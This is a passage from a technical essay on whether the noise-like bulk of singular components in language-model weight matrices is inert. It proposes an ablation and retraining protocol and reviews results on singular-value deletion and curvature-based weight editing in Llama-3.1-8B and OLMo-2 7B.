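| Delete the top 1% of components | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Add a random change with the same singular values | 54.8 | 3.1 |
| Add a random change with a similar effect on the size of the activations | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Move the top 1% into random directions | 50.9 | 7.0 |
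| Delete the lowest 1% of components | 57.3 | 0.6 |

The statistical test was paired: it compared the edits on the same questions, so hard questions counted equally against both. It also used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, because we would expect one false positive by chance in 20 comparisons at the 5 percent level. Deleting the top components did more damage than the average random change in all 20 combinations, and 18 of the differences remained significant after the correction. The intervals cover uncertainty about the questions but not about the choice of random directions, since there were only five draws.

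Moving the top components into random directions removes the learned directions, just as deletion does, yet the loss was only 7.0 points, compared with 22.8 for deletion. Shihab and colleagues stress that this edit did more damage than the other random controls, which they take as evidence that the learned directions matter. But random directions of the right strength also made up for more than two thirds of the loss from deletion. Some of that loss may therefore have come from a change in the scale of the attention scores, which a deletion experiment without this control could not have revealed.

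Deleting the weakest half of the components left Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K at 57.9 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for the intact model. Accuracy was 58.5 percent when the remaining components were also enlarged by about 3 percent to restore the lost energy. With 1,319 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so these results are compatible with no effect or a small one.

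This is good evidence that GSM8K doesn't require those components in the edited layers, but not a clean test of the bulk. The 3 percent enlargement implies that the weakest half of the components held only about 6 percent of the energy. One head's query weights form a 128 by 4,096 matrix, and in noise of that shape the weakest half would hold more than 40 percent. Many of the deleted components may therefore have been lower outliers or part of a bulk with a much lower noise level than the matrix's overall variance suggests.

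Shihab and colleagues also edited Llama-3.1-8B's nine chosen layers one at a time, and GSM8K accuracy fell by between 4.9 and 21.2 points. The nine losses add up to 99.5 points, more than the model's entire score, but editing all nine layers together lowered accuracy by only 34.3. They list redundancy as a possible reason, but the kind of redundancy described above would make the joint loss larger than the sum. A shared bottleneck is more plausible, since a calculation that one edit has broken can't fail again. Adding up the losses from single deletions can therefore overstate the joint effect as well as understate it.

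The exact numbers should be read with some caution, because one table implies that Llama-3.1-8B lost 26.9 points on MMLU, while another gives 13.8 for what appears to be the same edit. The experiment's design is more useful here than the figures, but it has to be applied to the bulk.

### A protocol for the bulk

A full test would go through these steps in order:

1. Fix both edges of the bulk with a method that gives the right answer on purely random matrices of the same shape.
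2. Delete the whole bulk, and also graded fractions of it, leaving the outliers at both ends in place.
3. Compare the damage with that of matched controls.
4. Replace the bulk with fresh random directions that have the same singular values.
5. Freeze the replacement and retrain only the later layers.
6. Evaluate every version on text prediction, rare facts and knowledge tasks, and fine-tune it to see how well it learns something new.

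The check on random matrices takes little compute, and it would have exposed the flaw in the median formula, which treats almost a third of a square noise matrix as outliers. The expected error rate depends on the settings. Nishikawa and colleagues, for example, set their upper edge so that about one pure noise matrix in ten should have a singular value above it. The researcher should also add a few strong components to the random matrices, because a method may work on pure noise but overestimate the noise level when such components are present. It would also help to repeat the later steps with only the middle 80 percent of the bulk, since a large change in the results would mean that they depend on where the edges are.

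For the graded deletions, the researcher can delete randomly chosen components of the bulk, making several random selections for each fraction. Alternatively, the researcher can shrink the whole bulk in stages, which avoids having to choose components. Shihab and colleagues used staged shrinking on the top 1 percent of singular values in Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying those values by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 reduced GSM8K accuracy from 57.8 percent to 53.9, 46.8, 38.6 and 32.7 percent, respectively. With either method, the researcher should adjust the layer's offset to restore the average output of the removed part.

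If the components have small, independent effects, the loss rises in proportion to the number deleted. If they share one signal, the loss rises slowly at first and then faster, and if they are redundant, it stays flat until too few remain. The test should also delete components from the same type of matrix in many layers at once, because another layer could hold a spare copy of what was deleted.

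Matched controls are harder to build for the bulk than for a few strong components. If the bulk holds 95 percent of a matrix's components, too few remain to delete an equal number as a control. The researcher can instead add a random change with the same singular values as the bulk, using at least five draws. A second control should change the layer's output on real inputs by as much as deleting the bulk does.

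The replacement step has to leave the outliers untouched. If the bulk is UΣVᵀ, it can be replaced with URΣQᵀVᵀ, where R and Q are random rotations. The new components stay in the space the old ones occupied, so they don't overlap with the outliers, and the matrix keeps exactly the same singular values. Shihab and colleagues drew their random directions from the whole space, which is reasonable for two components out of 128, but a bulk drawn this way would overlap with the outliers.

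Retraining lets the later layers adapt to the new random directions, but it can't restore learned content that is neither in the rest of the network nor in the retraining text. The retraining text should therefore omit some facts that the original model got right. If the retrained model gets them right again, they weren't stored only in the old bulk. The intact model and the model without a bulk should get the same retraining, to show how much of any improvement comes from the extra training. Retraining works best after an edit to an early or middle layer, because enough later layers remain to adapt.

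The evaluation has to go beyond text prediction because average loss can hide large changes. When Shihab and colleagues deleted the top 1 percent of components from both attention and feed-forward weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.22, but the average on the five benchmarks fell by 27.4 points. The evaluation should also include fine-tuning, because a bulk with no current function could still make later learning easier. It should compare how quickly and how well each version learns a new task with the same data and training budget.

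### What each possibility predicts

The table lists the results we would expect if the whole bulk were of one kind. It includes a case in which the bulk's directions don't matter but its overall scale does. This could happen if a later normalization step divides by the total size of the output, part of which comes from the bulk. The table omits the first step of the protocol because all five kinds of bulk can fit the noise law.

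| Step | Inert | Unlearned but relied on | Learned, useful, spread out | Learned and harmful | Only the scale matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole bulk | No change | Worse | Worse | Better on some tasks | Worse |
| Delete graded fractions | Flat | Damage grows, perhaps after a flat start | Damage grows, perhaps after a flat start | Gain grows | Damage grows with the output removed |
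| Compare with a random change of equal size | Deletion does no more damage | Deletion does more damage | Deletion does more damage | Only deletion helps | Both do damage by changing the scale |
| Replace with fresh random directions | No change | Worse | Worse | Better on the same tasks | No change |
| Retrain later layers only | No further change | Recovers, including facts left out of retraining | Facts stored in the bulk stay lost | Gain remains | No further change |
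| Test knowledge and rare facts | No loss | Broad loss that retraining repairs | Lasting loss, perhaps only on rare facts | Gains on some tasks, possible losses on others | Loss after deletion, none after replacement |
| Fine-tune on a new task | Learns as well as before | Learns about as well once later layers have adapted | May learn less well | Learns as well or better | Learns as well with the replacement |

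Telling learned content from unlearned weights that later layers rely on depends almost entirely on the retraining step. Deletion, the matched control and the replacement step don't separate the two. Replacement mainly identifies the scale-only case, which would look like stored content if deletion were the only test.

Retraining can leave the question open, though. Full recovery could mean that the old bulk held nothing learned, or that the later layers relearned what it held. Leaving facts out of the retraining text helps prevent the layers from relearning them, but grammar and arithmetic are much harder to exclude. Poor recovery is also ambiguous, because the retraining may have been too short or the later layers too few. Plotting recovery against the amount of retraining would help show which explanation applies.

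A real bulk is likely to be a mixture, so its results will probably fall between the columns. Suppose deletion raises the loss by 0.20, replacement by 0.12, and replacement followed by retraining by 0.05. The 0.20 increase can be split into 0.08 from scale, 0.07 from unlearned weights and 0.05 from learned content only if the three effects are additive and retraining repairs everything except lost content.

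The results would also be hard to interpret if deleting the bulk did no damage but replacing it with random directions did. Training might have arranged the bulk so that its response to common inputs doesn't affect the outputs that later layers use. Deleting it would then be harmless even though training had shaped it, while a random replacement would add noise to those outputs.

Damage from deleting the bulk also doesn't prove that it contains separate learned components, because the bulk carries part of the response of components above the detection threshold. Deleting or replacing the bulk removes that part, and retraining may compensate by making later layers more sensitive to what is left.

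Even if no edit changes any test result, the bulk may contain useful and harmful parts that cancel each other. Deleting a different random half of the bulk in each of several trials could reveal them, because an uneven split would improve results in some trials and worsen them in others. This method can fail if the two are finely mixed, because every half will then contain similar amounts of both.

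### Sorting weights by loss curvature

All of these steps use the singular value decomposition, which sorts a matrix's contents without using the data. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead sort the contents by how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. They studied OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training text is public.

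For each feed-forward matrix, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and calculated two averages:

A = average of aaᵀ
G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The eigenvectors of A are input directions vⱼ, and their eigenvalues μⱼ measure how large the inputs are along them. The eigenvectors of G are output directions uᵢ, and their eigenvalues λᵢ measure how strongly the loss responds to them. The weight matrix W is the sum of the terms cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

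Under an approximation called K-FAC, the loss curvature along one of these terms is about λᵢμⱼ. If the model is close to a minimum of the loss, setting cᵢⱼ to zero should raise the loss by about ½λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ². Under the same approximation, the increases for different terms add up, so the method gives a rough estimate of the effect of deleting components together without a separate measurement for each. The estimate holds only for small changes, and it would miss redundancy in which nothing happens until most of the components are gone.

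Merullo and colleagues edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers. They kept the highest-curvature terms that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature and deleted the rest. Word-for-word recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent, while perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
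|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The same edit can look harmful, harmless or beneficial, depending on the task. The edited model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. In one problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. On a test of true-or-false expressions, its accuracy rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

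Merullo and colleagues explain these differences as an effect of averaging. A memorized passage is very sensitive to changes in the few weight directions it uses, but different passages use different directions, so the curvature along each one is small when averaged over many texts. A search for inert weights could therefore mistake these directions for unimportant ones. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on one text in 10,000 and zero on the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 on every text. The averages are 0.01 and 1, so the first direction looks a hundred times less important, although it matters a hundred times more for that one text.

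Rare facts seem to follow this pattern. Accuracy fell by up to 78 percent of its original value on the least common relations, such as a company and its chief executive, but changed by no more than a few points on the most common, such as a country and its largest city. The ranking from common to rare is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Directions with low average curvature can therefore still have a function. Merullo and colleagues also caution that the flat directions could hold precise and sophisticated structure as well as memorized text.

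Sorting by curvature worked better than truncating by singular value on some measures but not all. At a similar perplexity, recitation of training passages fell to 3.0 percent with truncation and 3.4 percent with the curvature method, while recitation of famous quotations fell to 17.5 and 16.1 percent. The methods differed more in a vision transformer trained with a tenth of its labels wrong. Both reduced the memorized wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent with the curvature method and only to 67.8 percent with truncation. Merullo and colleagues used memorized examples to decide which layers to edit in both kinds of model, so the procedure partly depended on what they wanted to remove.

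Their method could add a check to the protocol, although they didn't separate a bulk from the outliers. A researcher could apply it to the bulk alone, writing the bulk and each of its random replacements as a sum of terms cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. If the bulk were independent noise, its coefficients in high-curvature directions would be about as large as those of the replacements. Consistently larger coefficients there would suggest that training had put something in the bulk that affects the loss, even if every singular value fitted the noise law.

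### The dependence on data

One objection applies to every test described here. Deleting any component changes a layer's response to some input, because an input along the component's direction v used to produce σu and now produces nothing. Whether the deletion matters depends on how often the model receives such inputs and what it has to do with them. A bulk that is inert on English web text might still be necessary for Basque, chess notation or a task the model is trained on later.

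The objection is correct, so "inert" has to refer to a stated range of uses. The tests are still useful within that range. If a researcher draws n documents at random from it and finds no damage in any of them, the share of affected documents is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 documents, the limit is 0.3 percent. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to compress a model for one purpose, but it is weak evidence for ignoring the bulk when explaining everything a model has learned, because 0.3 percent of a large training set is a lot of text.

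Averages can also hide damage to some of the documents tested. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu's bottom-band changes had a much larger average effect on the predictions than the random changes did, but they had the larger effect in only 47 to 68 percent of documents, depending on the model. A test of the bulk should therefore report the effect on the worst-affected tenth of documents as well as the mean. It should report the same figures for the random controls, because some documents will look badly affected by chance after any edit.

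Xu also repeated the comparison on computer code, at earlier positions in the text and in instruction-tuned models. In all 56 combinations of model, type of text and position, the smallest directions had an unusually large effect on the predictions relative to how far the changes moved the logits. Such repetition is more important for claims that the bulk is inert, because a lack of damage supports inertness only for the kinds of text and tasks tested, while a reproducible loss on one kind of text is enough to show that a model uses its bulk.
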